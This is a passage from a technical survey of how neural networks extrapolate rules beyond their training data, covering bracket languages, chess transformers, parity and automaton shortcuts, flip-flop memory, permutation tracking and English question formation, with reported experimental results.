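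High scores on the bracket languages may be easier to achieve than they look, because every broken prompt starts with `)[` followed by correctly matched brackets. If a network ignored the stray round bracket, the rest would be an ordinary string with one square bracket left to close.

Several choices make the ranking of architectures uncertain. For each run, the researchers reported the highest accuracy reached during training, which favours architectures whose scores fluctuate. They also took the most probable symbol at each step as the network's output. When they instead sampled symbols from the networks' probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best overall. Some training sets were also tiny, with 128 strings for aⁿbⁿ and 85 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

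The task is not easy for people either. In a pilot study, 14 people saw three example strings and then completed broken prompts. They satisfied the remaining rule 65% of the time on the first language and 42% on aⁿbⁿ. The researchers offer these figures only as a rough guide.

### Ordering before counting

Mészáros and colleagues also followed a transformer as it learned aⁿbⁿ. They recorded the probability it gave to each of the 256 possible strings of eight letters. Nine of these strings obey the ordering rule, 70 obey the counting rule, and only `aaaabbbb` obeys both.

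At the start, the transformer spread its probability roughly evenly across strings. After 600 passes through the data, it favoured strings that obeyed the ordering rule, which was easier to learn, whether or not their counts were equal. Near the end of training, after 9,700 passes, it had narrowed its output to strings that obeyed both rules, and `aaaabbbb` was by far the most likely.

The ordering rule is easier because a network only needs to track whether a b has already appeared, while the equal-count rule requires it to keep a tally. The researchers attribute the sequence to a preference for simpler rules, which they formalize as a prior over computer programs.

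An LSTM went through the same stages, but its first stage was shorter. Mamba gave the most probability to correctly ordered strings before any training, so its results are weaker evidence that networks learn the easier rule first. Each of these training histories comes from a single seed.

The bracket networks also tended to learn the easier rule first, but many of them kept following it. A difference between the two training tasks can explain this. A model that predicts symbols divides a fixed amount of probability among all strings, so giving any to `aaabbbbb` leaves less for valid strings and raises its loss. This pushes the model from the ordering rule to the full language. A bracket classifier that follows the equal-count rule already gets every training label right, so the labels create no pressure to change rules.

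### From short strings to chess

Three of the same researchers, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, later applied the idea to a much larger network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the best move in a chess position, as judged by the program Stockfish. They removed from the training data positions that can arise only when a pawn has been promoted to another piece, such as those with three white queens. They then tested whether the transformer chose legal moves in kinds of positions it had never seen.

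| Position | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one type than a game starts with | 97% | 30% |
| Two bishops of one side on the same colour | 98% | 31% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96% | 23% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90% | 2% |

The transformer's ability to follow the rules of movement carried over to unusual positions much better than its ability to find a good move. In another set of such positions, taken from chess puzzles, its only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king. It made this mistake in 4 of 342 positions with a pinned piece. Here too, the transformer learned an easy rule first, which was to move only its own pieces.

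These results make it unlikely that rule extrapolation occurs only in tiny networks and on short strings. But the test is less specific than the bracket test. A third queen moves like the other two, so a network that has learned how each piece moves needs no new rule for it. The researchers also did not compare the rules of chess with a specific alternative set of rules, so the scores do not show what the network had learned when it chose an illegal move.

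### When a network follows a rule

A network follows a rule over a range of inputs if it gives the rule's answer throughout that range. If it gives the rule's answer only on the test strings, it merely matches the rule. A cluster shows that separately trained networks give similar answers, which random errors would not produce, but it does not show which rule they share or whether their answers are also similar on other strings.

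The evidence is strongest for the 66 networks that accepted all 1,000 distinguishing strings. If a network accepts all 1,000 random strings, we can be 95% confident that it would reject fewer than about 0.3% of strings drawn in the same way. We can reasonably say that these networks follow the equal-count rule within the lengths tested.

It is harder to say what the high-scoring networks follow, because there are other rules between equal count and nesting. Suppose a network requires equal counts but lets closing brackets run ahead of opening ones by up to k at any point. Every value of k fits all the training data. On the distinguishing strings of length 20, these rules would score:

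| Largest lead allowed for closing brackets | Score under the nesting rule |
|---|---|
| 0 (nesting rule) | 100% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 23% |
| No limit (equal-count rule) | 0% |

A network that scores 75% might therefore follow a rule that tolerates small violations, or it might follow the nesting rule with many random errors. Sorting its mistakes by how far the closing brackets ran ahead of the opening ones would help distinguish the two.

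A similar problem affects the transformers' 66% on aⁿbⁿ. Of the 251 broken eight-letter prompts, 69 already have equal counts, 89 have more a's and 93 have more b's. A model that always stops immediately succeeds on the first 69, or 27.5%, which is exactly the linear model's score. Mamba's 30% is barely better. A model that adds b's until the counts match, but never writes an a after a b, succeeds on 158 prompts, or 62.9%. It would fail on strings with more b's than a's, such as `bbaab`.

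That figure equals the best score among the 20 transformers that Reizinger and colleagues trained on valid strings alone. The match could be a coincidence, but a network could have reached any of those scores without learning a general rule of equal counts. The later transformers averaged slightly more, so at least one run must have scored higher than this policy. The 93 prompts with more b's would show whether a network can add a's when they are needed.

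Tests that check only the next symbol or move also can't show whether a network distinguishes states that have the same legal next steps. The same symbols are legal after `(` and after `(((`, although the strings need different numbers of closing brackets. A network that tracked only what is legal next would treat the two alike. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a similar tendency in networks trained on the board game Othello. On a measure of how well a network distinguishes different board positions, a transformer scored 0.46 when the positions had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. Four other architectures showed the same pattern.

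The networks Li and colleagues trained are small enough that an experimenter could test them on every short string, which would remove the uncertainty for those strings. There are about 1.4 million bracket strings of even length up to 20. There are more than a trillion at length 40 alone, so any claim about the full training range has to rest on a sample or on evidence from inside the network, such as the attention patterns that Li and colleagues found predict which rule a network follows.

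## Automata and permutations: shortcuts that work within the training range

Many of the bracket networks followed a rule that gives wrong answers even on short strings. A network can also fail less visibly, by using a method that gives the intended rule's answer on almost every string like those it trained on but gives wrong answers on longer or unusual strings. Transformers often do this when tracking an automaton's state.

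### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Researchers use the word "shortcut" in two senses. Often it means a heuristic that is right on many inputs but does not define the language, such as judging a bracket string by its first bracket. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use it to mean a parallel shortcut, a computation that reproduces many steps of an automaton in a few layers without going through the states one by one. A parallel shortcut can be exactly right for every string up to some length.

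The two senses of "shortcut" overlap when a network learns a parallel shortcut only partly, with parity as the simplest example. Such a network answers common inputs correctly but fails on rare ones, as a network using a heuristic would.

### Counting ones

A transformer can get the same answers as the two-state parity automaton in a single layer. An attention head that gives equal weight to every position so far computes the proportion of ones, which together with the position gives the number of ones. The layer's small feedforward network, which processes each position separately, can then convert this number into "odd" or "even". On 1101, the running counts are 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the answers are odd, even, even and odd, the same as the automaton's states.

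The weak point is converting the count of 1s into an answer. The right answer alternates with every additional 1, but a feedforward network made of standard units computes a line with a limited number of bends, and it needs roughly one bend for each count. Beyond the last bend, the line continues straight and no longer alternates. In effect, the network has a lookup table with entries only for the counts in its training data. Liu and colleagues' construction for counters therefore needs more units as strings get longer, unless the units themselves compute a repeating function such as a sine wave.

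To test whether trained transformers count in this way, the researchers trained them on strings of 40 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only about one such string in 900 contains 30 or more ones, and fewer than one in a billion contains 38 or more. The test strings were also 40 bits long, but the researchers varied the probability of a 1 from 5% to 95%. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as this probability moved away from 50%, while an LSTM's stayed at 100%. No position was new, so unfamiliar counts are a more likely cause than unfamiliar positions. Accuracy also fell as the number of ones in a test string moved away from its usual value in training.

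A pure lookup table doesn't explain why the transformers did worse on strings with few ones than on strings with many, since every training string passes through the low counts near its beginning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had also learned to associate low counts with early positions. In a test string with few ones, a low count occurs at a late position. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this explanation.

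### Combining transitions instead of following states

Parity is an easy case because only the number of ones matters. For most automata, the order of the symbols matters too. Liu and colleagues studied semiautomata, which are automata without accepting states. The task is to output the state after every symbol. If qₜ is the state after t symbols, σₜ is the symbol at position t and δ is the transition function, then:

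qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

An RNN can apply this formula directly, once per symbol. A transformer could do the same with one layer per symbol, but real transformers have far fewer layers than their inputs have symbols. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T, the length of the string. They also look for solutions whose width grows at most polynomially in T, because a wide enough network could memorize the answer to every string.

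Such a shortcut exists for every semiautomaton. The idea is to treat each symbol as a function that turns one state into another. For parity, 1 is the function "flip" and 0 is the function "stay". Two neighbouring functions can be combined into one without knowing the state they will act on. For the string 11010010, the rounds are:

| Round | Functions |
|---|---|
| Start | flip, flip, stay, flip, stay, stay, flip, stay |
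| 1 | stay, flip, stay, flip |
| 2 | flip, flip |
| 3 | stay |

The whole string therefore leaves the state unchanged, so the answer is "even". Each round halves the number of functions, so a string of 100 symbols needs seven rounds. The method works because function composition is associative, meaning that the grouping does not affect the result as long as the order stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out this method with depth proportional to log T, where T is the length of the string.

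For solvable semiautomata, the depth need not grow with the string length T. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 to break the semiautomaton down into a chain of simpler machines, of which only two kinds are necessary. A modular counter wraps around after reaching its maximum, as the parity automaton does, and a memory unit keeps a value until a symbol overwrites it. One transformer layer can simulate either kind, and the length of the chain depends on the number of states but not on T.

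"Solvable" is a term from group theory. In a solvable semiautomaton, any symbols that rearrange the states generate a group that breaks down into modular counters. Every group of rearrangements of up to four objects breaks down this way, but the group of all rearrangements of five objects does not. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of constant depth, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton on long strings, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. They expect the classes to be different.

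An automaton's structure can also allow a shallower solution than the general theorem provides. One example is a walker on a row of squares with a wall at each end, where a step into a wall has no effect. Two layers are enough to track the walker's position, however many squares there are. The first adds up the moves, and the second finds the last time the walker was at a wall, because moves before then no longer affect its position. In a trained four-layer network, the researchers found attention patterns of both types: nearly equal attention to all earlier moves in the first layer, and heads in the last layer that picked out positions where the walker was at a wall.

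### What training finds

To test whether training finds the shortcuts that have been proved to exist, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using strings of 100 symbols. Each task has more than 10³⁰ such strings, and each network trained on at most a million, so it could not memorize the answers. On every task, the best of 20 runs at some depth predicted more than 99% of the states correctly on new strings of the same kind.

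The number of layers that training required did not follow the theory closely:

| Task | Solvable? | Layers at which the best run first exceeded 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Walker on nine squares | yes | 2 |
| Even rearrangements of four objects | yes | 10 |
| All rearrangements of four objects | yes | 13 |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | no | 7 |
| All rearrangements of five objects | no | 13 |

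A rearrangement is even if an even number of swaps can produce it. The task using even rearrangements of four objects is contained in the corresponding task with five, yet the four-object task needed more layers. The researchers suggest that the five-object task may be easier to learn because each of its labels carries more information. They did not try to distinguish constant-depth solutions from logarithmic-depth ones, which would require tests over a wide range of lengths.

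Training was also unstable. On parity, the best of the 20 eight-layer networks predicted 99.7% of states correctly, but the median was 84.9%. Parity is hard to learn partly because knowing all but one of the bits reveals nothing about the answer. A network with 99% accuracy still gets an average of one state wrong per 100-symbol string.

The solutions did not carry over to longer strings. After training on strings of 40 symbols, transformers lost accuracy sharply at greater lengths, both on parity and on brackets of two types nested at most four deep. LSTMs stayed at 100% accuracy on strings of up to 128 symbols. Randomly shifting the positions during training, which exposed the transformers to higher position numbers, helped but did not make them reliable. Removing the position encoding had a similar effect.

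Liu and colleagues remedied this by making the transformer work step by step. They placed the correct state after each symbol in the training input, so that the network read σ₁, q₁, σ₂, q₂ and so on. At test time, the network's own predictions replaced the correct states. Written intermediate results like these are called a scratchpad. The scratchpad was not enough on its own, because a network can still use its parallel shortcut instead of the written states. So they also biased attention toward recent positions, which hold the previous state and the current symbol. With both changes, the transformers reached 100% accuracy on longer strings and on strings with unusual numbers of ones. This method is slower, because the network has to produce the states one after another.

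### Remembering one bit

Parity tests whether a transformer can learn a modular counter. The other component in the Krohn–Rhodes theorem is the memory unit. The same team tested its simplest form, the flip-flop, in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). A flip-flop string is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instruction w (write) stores its bit, i (ignore) does nothing, and r (read) must be followed by the last stored bit. The string `w0i1i0r0` is valid, but `w0i1w1r0` is not, because the last write stored a 1. The network's task is to predict the bit after each r.

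All strings had 256 instructions. The researchers trained on one mixture of instructions and tested on two others as well:

| Strings | Write | Read | Ignore | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 1% | 1% | 98% | 353,875 |
| Dense | 45% | 45% | 10% | 345,781 |

Sparse strings test memory over long distances. The chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no write is 37% in the sparse strings, compared with about 1 in 38,000 in the training strings. In dense strings, the last write is usually close by, but the network could confuse it with many earlier writes. Any string in either test set could also occur in training, although most are extremely unlikely to.

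The main transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters, and the researchers trained it 500 times with different seeds. Transformers that had finished learning the task made no errors on strings like those in training, but they made occasional errors, in no clear pattern, on the sparse and dense strings. The error rate varied greatly between seeds and even within a single training run. An LSTM with only 133,000 parameters and a twentieth of the training made no errors on either test set in any of 100 runs.

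The transformers seem to have learned an imprecise version of the intended computation, because a simple heuristic does not explain their errors. A network that looked only at the last few instructions would do well on dense strings but would have to guess whenever the last write was further back. The transformers got most of the long-distance reads right and still made errors on dense strings. A small test can easily miss this kind of failure. If a network gets one in 10,000 answers wrong, a test with 1,000 answers will show no errors about 90% of the time.

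Part of the difficulty may come from the way attention works. To read the stored bit, a head should put nearly all its weight on the last write. Suppose that its scores cannot go outside the range from −s to s. Among T positions, the largest weight it can give to any one of them is then:

1 / (1 + (T − 1)e⁻²ˢ)

With s = 3, this limit is 91% for 40 positions but 44% for 512. Liu and colleagues note that a low weight need not cause an error, because a network can learn to make the ignored symbols contribute nothing to the sum. In that case only the number of writes matters, which could explain some of the errors on dense strings.

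Training on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings was by far the most effective remedy, and 6 of 25 networks trained this way made no detectable errors. Of course, this turns the rare strings into ordinary training strings, so it no longer tests how the network extends the rule. Most other changes gave weaker or uneven improvements:

- **More training:** more strings of the original kind, or more passes through them, reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones.
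- **Larger networks:** neither depth nor width had a consistent effect.
- **Dropout:** randomly setting half of the numbers in the input vectors to zero during training reduced errors on sparse strings by a factor of about 100.
- **Position encoding:** fixed encodings worked better than learned ones on dense strings.
- **Sharper attention:** a penalty for spreading attention over many positions reduced errors about tenfold, but a sharpened head could still put all its weight on the wrong write.

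The researchers trained 10,625 transformers and found no setting that reliably eliminated errors on both test sets without including rare strings in the training data.

### The broad survey and its later revisions

The earlier survey by Delétang and colleagues had suggested that the problem was widespread. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Besides the usual architectures, they tested RNNs with an added stack or tape for memory. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that the best of ten seeds predicted correctly on some of the tasks. Chance is 20% for sorting and for tracking a position on a circle, and 50% for the others.

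| Task | Level | RNN | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Position on a circle | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 |
| Repeat a string twice | Context-sensitive | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50 | 53 | 59 | 53 | 52 |
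| Sort symbols | Context-sensitive | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 |

The three kinds of RNN roughly matched the levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. Plain RNNs succeeded on regular tasks, RNNs with a stack also succeeded on most context-free tasks, and RNNs with a tape succeeded on most context-sensitive tasks as well. Some networks appeared to have learned the expected method; on string reversal, for example, the stack RNNs pushed every symbol onto the stack and then removed them one by one. Transformers and LSTMs did not fit the hierarchy. Both could sort, which only requires counting how often each symbol occurs, but transformers failed on parity.

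Delétang and colleagues cautioned that a failure shows only that their training procedure did not find a solution, and that success at length 500 does not guarantee success at every length. But they suggested that more data and larger transformers might never be enough for such tasks.

Later experiments on semiautomata showed that transformers can learn regular tasks very well within the training lengths, so their low scores in the survey reflect a failure to generalize to longer inputs. Butoi and colleagues found that the ranking of architectures also depends on whether the task is recognition or transduction.

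*Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) repeated the four regular tasks at the same lengths and added 17 others. It reported averages over three seeds instead of the best of ten, which made recurrent networks look less dependable. The LSTM averaged 60% on the circle task and the RNN 77% on Even Pairs, although the best seeds in the earlier survey had reached 100% on both.

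Transformers still scored 50% on parity. Delétang and colleagues had attributed such failures to unfamiliar positions, because first-layer activity looked very different on strings of length 150 than on strings of length 40. But one transformer in the 2026 experiments also scored 50%, even though its encoding drew position numbers at random from a wide range during training, so that longer strings contained few numbers it hadn't seen. This result and the failures on strings of unchanged length suggest that unfamiliar positions are not the main problem on parity.

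Pert and colleagues also built a network that works in parallel and still handles longer strings. It learns a single operation for combining two vectors and applies it to neighbouring pairs until one vector remains, as in the table of flips above. It uses the same weights in every round, and longer strings get more rounds. It scored 100% on 18 of the 21 tasks, including parity. It averaged 96% to 98.5% on the other three, which were bracket languages with maximum depths of 6, 8 and 12. It reached at least 99.9% on these after training on longer strings, which contain more of the possible combinations.

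Parallel computation therefore doesn't explain why shortcuts fail. A network that counts ones has to handle new numbers on longer strings, but combining "odd" and "even" only ever produces one of those same two values. An ordinary transformer could also use the second method, but only up to the length its fixed number of layers allows.

### Tracking permutations

The experiments so far do not show which parallel shortcut a transformer has learned. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated this with permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. The network reads a sequence of permutations and, after each one, must output the overall rearrangement so far. S₃ is the set of all six permutations of three objects, and S₅ is the set of all 120 permutations of five.

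Each digit in a permutation's name gives an object's new position. Starting from ABC, the permutation 213 moves the first object to position 2 and the second to position 1, which gives BAC. The permutation 132 then swaps the objects in positions 2 and 3, which gives BCA. Overall, A has moved to position 3, B to position 1 and C to position 2, so the combined permutation is 312. Applying them in the opposite order gives CAB, or 231, so the order matters.

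Every permutation is either odd or even, depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce. In S₃, the permutations 132, 213 and 321 are odd, and 123, 231 and 312 are even. The parity of a sequence depends only on how many odd permutations it contains. For example, 213 and 132 are both odd, so their combination is even.

The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each task, using 90% for training and the rest for analysis. In most experiments, they started with Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters already trained on ordinary text. They compared the trained networks with four possible algorithms and found that each network used one of two algorithms, or something close to one of them. They found no evidence that any network went through the permutations one at a time or used a constant-depth method, although one exists for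 S₃.

### The associative algorithm

The associative algorithm combines permutations in groups that double in size, as in the logarithmic-depth construction. In each layer, every position combines its own result with the result from an earlier position. After one layer, a position holds the combination of the last two permutations. After two layers, it holds the last four, and after seven, up to 128. For the sequence 213, 132, 231, 213, the positions hold:

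| Layer | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 213 | 132 | 231 | 213 |
| 1 | 213 | 312 | 213 | 132 |
| 2 | 213 | 312 | 123 | 213 |

In the second layer, position 4 combines 312, the product of the first two permutations, with 132, the product of the last two, to get 213. The bottom row contains the correct answer for every position.

### The parity-associative algorithm

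The parity-associative algorithm splits the problem into two parts:

1. In the early layers, the network counts the odd permutations up to each position and works out whether the total is odd or even. This rules out half of the possible answers.
2. Over the following layers, it works out which of the remaining answers is right by combining groups that double in size.

The example sequence contains three odd permutations, so the answer must be 132, 213 or 321. To choose between them, a network could sort the six permutations into three pairs, each with one even and one odd member: 123 with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321. If the second part of the computation selects the first pair, the answer is its odd member, 213.

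Li, Guo and Andreas found this structure inside networks trained on S₃. When they plotted the networks' internal vectors for the six answers, the points formed a triangular prism, with the even permutations at one end, the odd ones at the other, and each connecting edge joining a pair. Different networks formed different pairs. It is less clear how the networks combine the pairs from one layer to the next, and the researchers suspect that this step relies partly on memorization or heuristics.

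Parity alone is a heuristic for this task, since in S₃ a random guess among the three permutations with the right parity is correct only a third of the time. These networks therefore combine parity, which is easy to compute but gives only part of the answer, with a parallel shortcut.

### Evidence from inside the networks

The most direct evidence comes from activation patching, which tests whether a network uses particular internal vectors. The researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence so that the final answer also changed. They then ran the network on the changed sequence, but replaced one layer's vectors at the first t positions with those from the original sequence. If the network returned to its original answer, the replaced vectors must have contained the information it needed about the first permutation.

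In the associative algorithm, this information moves to later positions as it passes through the layers, so the number of positions that must be replaced should roughly double with each layer. Some networks showed this pattern. Others showed it only when the original and changed sequences had answers of the same parity. When the parities differed, replacements beyond the early layers fully restored the original answer only if they covered the whole sequence. Replacing fewer positions could restore other information about the answer, but the parity stayed wrong. We would expect this if the final position had already received the parity in an early layer.

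The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from the vectors in a given layer. In both groups of networks, the accuracy of probes for the full answer rose roughly exponentially with depth. Probes for parity succeeded in early layers of the parity-associative networks, but only in the last layer or not at all in the associative networks. A probe can find information that the network never uses, but here the probe results always agreed with the patching results about which algorithm a network had learned.

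Attention patterns were consistent with this. In a parity-associative network trained on S₃, one head attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In an associative network trained on the same task, the highest figure for any head was 3%.

The two groups also failed differently on long sequences. The researchers measured the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, both for the full answer and for its parity alone. The two lengths were the same in associative networks, but in parity-associative networks parity stayed accurate for longer, so at some lengths they still got the parity right but often gave the wrong permutation. Associative networks generally remained accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative networks did.

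These tests are better evidence for the division into two groups than for the exact algorithms. Li, Guo and Andreas point out that a network could pass all of them and still work somewhat differently from the proposed algorithms. For instance, the attention patterns in associative networks formed the expected kind of tree, but with extra and crossing branches.

### Steering a network to one algorithm

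Which algorithm a network would learn was visible early in training. Associative networks improved on parity and the full answer together, while parity-associative networks learned parity for the whole training length before they learned the full answer. Parity-associative networks also took longer to learn and ended with a higher loss. In further experiments on what determines which algorithm a network learns, the researchers could therefore classify networks after 10,000 training steps by how their accuracy changed with length, without repeating the patching and probing.

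Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a network learned. Architecture and earlier training also affected how often networks learned each one. Networks with the GPT-2 architecture split about evenly between the algorithms, whether or not they had been trained on text. Pythia networks usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been trained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Network size made little difference. The two architectures differ in several ways, including how they encode positions, and the experiments do not show which difference matters.

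The researchers could also steer networks by training them on another task first:

| First task | Algorithm learned afterwards on S₃ |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the combined permutation is odd or even | Parity-associative |
| Predict the next symbol in sequences where some symbols tend to occur together | Associative |
| Predict the next symbol in random sequences | Same mix as without a first task |

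The parity task switched even Pythia networks already trained on text to the parity-associative algorithm, although they would otherwise have favoured the associative one. The task directly teaches the first part of the parity-associative algorithm, which explains its effect. The second task's effect is harder to explain because that task does not involve combining permutations. The random-sequence control shows that practice at predicting these symbols is not enough. The networks need sequences with some statistical structure, and a second set with different co-occurrence patterns had the same effect.

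Starting with short sequences did not steer the networks towards the associative algorithm. The researchers had expected it to, because parity should be less useful on short sequences. They trained five GPT-2 networks on sequences of 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and 100. Two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. After the 25-permutation stage, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two associative networks generalised to 50.

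## Turning statements into questions: word order versus sentence structure

The permutation networks used different algorithms to give the same answers within the training lengths. In question formation, as in the bracket experiment, two rules agree on all the training data but give different outputs on new sentences.

To turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, English speakers move an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "don't") to the front. If the statement has two auxiliaries, a learner needs a rule for choosing between them:

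- **Linear rule:** move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- **Structural rule:** move the auxiliary of the main clause.

The structural rule is correct for English, so it is the intended rule here. Chomsky argued that children learn this rule even though they rarely hear sentences that distinguish it from the other one. He concluded that they must have an innate preference for rules based on structure. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) found that sentences that distinguish the rules made up about 0.2% of a text collection chosen to resemble what children hear. An experimenter using an artificial grammar can leave these sentences out of the training data and see which rule a network learns.

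### One ambiguous sentence and one distinguishing sentence

Most later studies use the task from McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* A small grammar with a 75-word vocabulary generates English-like statements, and a marker at the end of each one tells the network either to copy it or to turn it into a question. Some statements contain a relative clause with its own auxiliary:

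| Statement | Linear rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|---|
| my zebra does see the newts that don't sleep | does my zebra see the newts that don't sleep? | does my zebra see the newts that don't sleep? |
| my zebra that doesn't sleep does see the newts | doesn't my zebra that sleep does see the newts? | does my zebra that doesn't sleep see the newts? |

The first statement is ambiguous because the main clause's auxiliary, "does", is also its first auxiliary. In the second, the relative clause "that doesn't sleep" comes before the main clause's auxiliary, so the first auxiliary is the wrong one to move.

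The training set has 100,000 examples, half of them questions and half copies. The questions never come from statements with a relative clause on the subject, so they fit both rules. The copied statements include such clauses, so the training data still contains sentences of this form. The distinguishing set has 10,000 statements with a relative clause on the subject, all to be turned into questions.

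McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, because most networks made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. They left out statements whose two auxiliaries were the same word. They also left out those with one singular and one plural auxiliary, since a network could choose correctly by matching the auxiliary to the subject.

### Early results on architecture

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks of each type. They compared simple RNNs, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates like an LSTM but no separate memory cell. Some networks had attention, which gave them access to the state after every input word while producing the output, with states selected either by position or by content. The table shows the median percentage of distinguishing statements for which the first word of the output followed the structural rule.

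| Network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | failed the training task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These differences have no obvious connection to grammar. One likely cause is that an LSTM's memory cell can hold numbers of any size, which helps it count words and so track their order, while a GRU's state is confined between −1 and 1. Confining the LSTM's cell in the same way raised its score with attention by position from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. Scores also varied with the random seed, ranging from 17% to 90% for simple RNNs with attention by content.

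A second task tested whether the high scores reflected a general preference for structure. The networks had to put past-tense sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks slept" into the present tense. The structural rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("sleeps"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun ("sleep"). All the networks in the table that learned this task almost always followed the linear rule, including the types that had favoured the structural rule on questions.

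Only one type of network followed the structural rule on both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. It combined words in the order given by each sentence's correct parse tree, a diagram of how the words group into phrases. With incorrect trees, its score on questions fell to 5%. An ordinary GRU given the correct grouping as brackets in the text scored 35%.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning the structural rule from text alone may require a network with syntactic structure built in. The tree network could still learn the linear rule perfectly from examples that required it, so its design favored the structural rule without ruling out the linear one. But the correct parse tree shows which clause is the main one, so the tree network received much of the information that the other networks had to discover.

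### The structural rule can appear late

Earlier studies had found that transformers also followed the linear rule, with scores below 20%. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) attribute much of this result to those studies ending training too early, when accuracy on familiar sentences stopped improving. They trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, using ten seeds for each depth. At the best depth, average accuracy on the distinguishing questions was below 40% at the usual stopping point but reached at least 80% by the end.

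They call this delay structural grokking, after "grokking", in which a network does well on new examples only long after it has fitted its training data. Here, the network already handles new sentences of familiar kinds, and later changes the rule it applies to unfamiliar kinds.

Depth also mattered. Networks of intermediate depth learned the structural rule most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. Some earlier studies had used one to three layers or twelve, which may also have contributed to their negative results. However, Murty and colleagues counted a training run as successful if its accuracy eventually crossed 80%, and later work showed that accuracy can fall again afterward.

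### The training objective and the two subnetworks

The earlier studies also differed in what they trained networks to predict. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on question formation under five objectives. Under the language modelling objective, the network predicts every word of the statement and the question. Under the others, it predicts only the question or some part of it, such as the auxiliary that should come first.

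All five objectives gave nearly perfect accuracy on familiar sentences, but only language modelling gave consistently high scores on the distinguishing sets of all five tasks. On English questions, it averaged about 75% over five seeds. The best alternative averaged 60%, and only after the researchers varied the network's depth, width and number of attention heads. GRUs without parse trees also learned the structural rule under language modelling, so this task does not require built-in syntactic structure.

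Ahuja and colleagues then looked for both rules inside a single network. They froze its weights and used 100 distinguishing examples to search for attention heads to switch off. After 15,000 training steps, the full network scored 30% on the distinguishing set. With one selection of heads it scored 100%, consistent with the structural rule. With another it scored 0% but still handled familiar sentences perfectly, consistent with the linear rule. The linear subnetwork became detectable after about 6,000 steps and the structural one after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both remained detectable for most of training, even after the full network began to favour the structural rule.

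A search through so many combinations of heads might create a rule instead of finding one already in the network. To check this, the researchers ran the same search on untrained networks and found neither rule. They also added 10,000 questions that distinguish the two rules, with the correct answers, to the 100,000 training examples. The full network then learned the structural rule within a few thousand steps, and 128 attempts with different search settings found no linear subnetwork. When the added examples required the linear rule instead, the search found no structural subnetwork.

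This suggests that ambiguous data cause both subnetworks to form, though perhaps not in every transformer. Networks with one attention head per layer averaged about 70% on the distinguishing set, but the search did not reliably find either subnetwork in them.

### The right first word in the wrong question

A network can choose the correct auxiliary and still get the rest of the question wrong, for example by leaving the auxiliary in its original place as well. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, therefore measured the probability a network gave to the whole question as well as to its first word. An ordinary transformer favoured the structural rule on the first word but the linear rule on the whole question.

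They also replaced one attention layer with a stack that can keep track of several possible parses at once. Without being given parse trees, these transformers assigned the fully correct question an average probability of 32%, though they still preferred the linear rule when changing tenses. Most networks in earlier work almost never produced the fully correct question. An exception was the tree network of McCoy and colleagues, which was given correct parse trees and got 69% of whole questions right. A high first-word score is therefore good evidence about how a network chooses an auxiliary, but weaker evidence that it has learned to form questions.

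### Copied sentences can decide the rule

The copied statements in the training set do not show how to form a question, yet they strongly affect which rule a network learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, distinguish two kinds:

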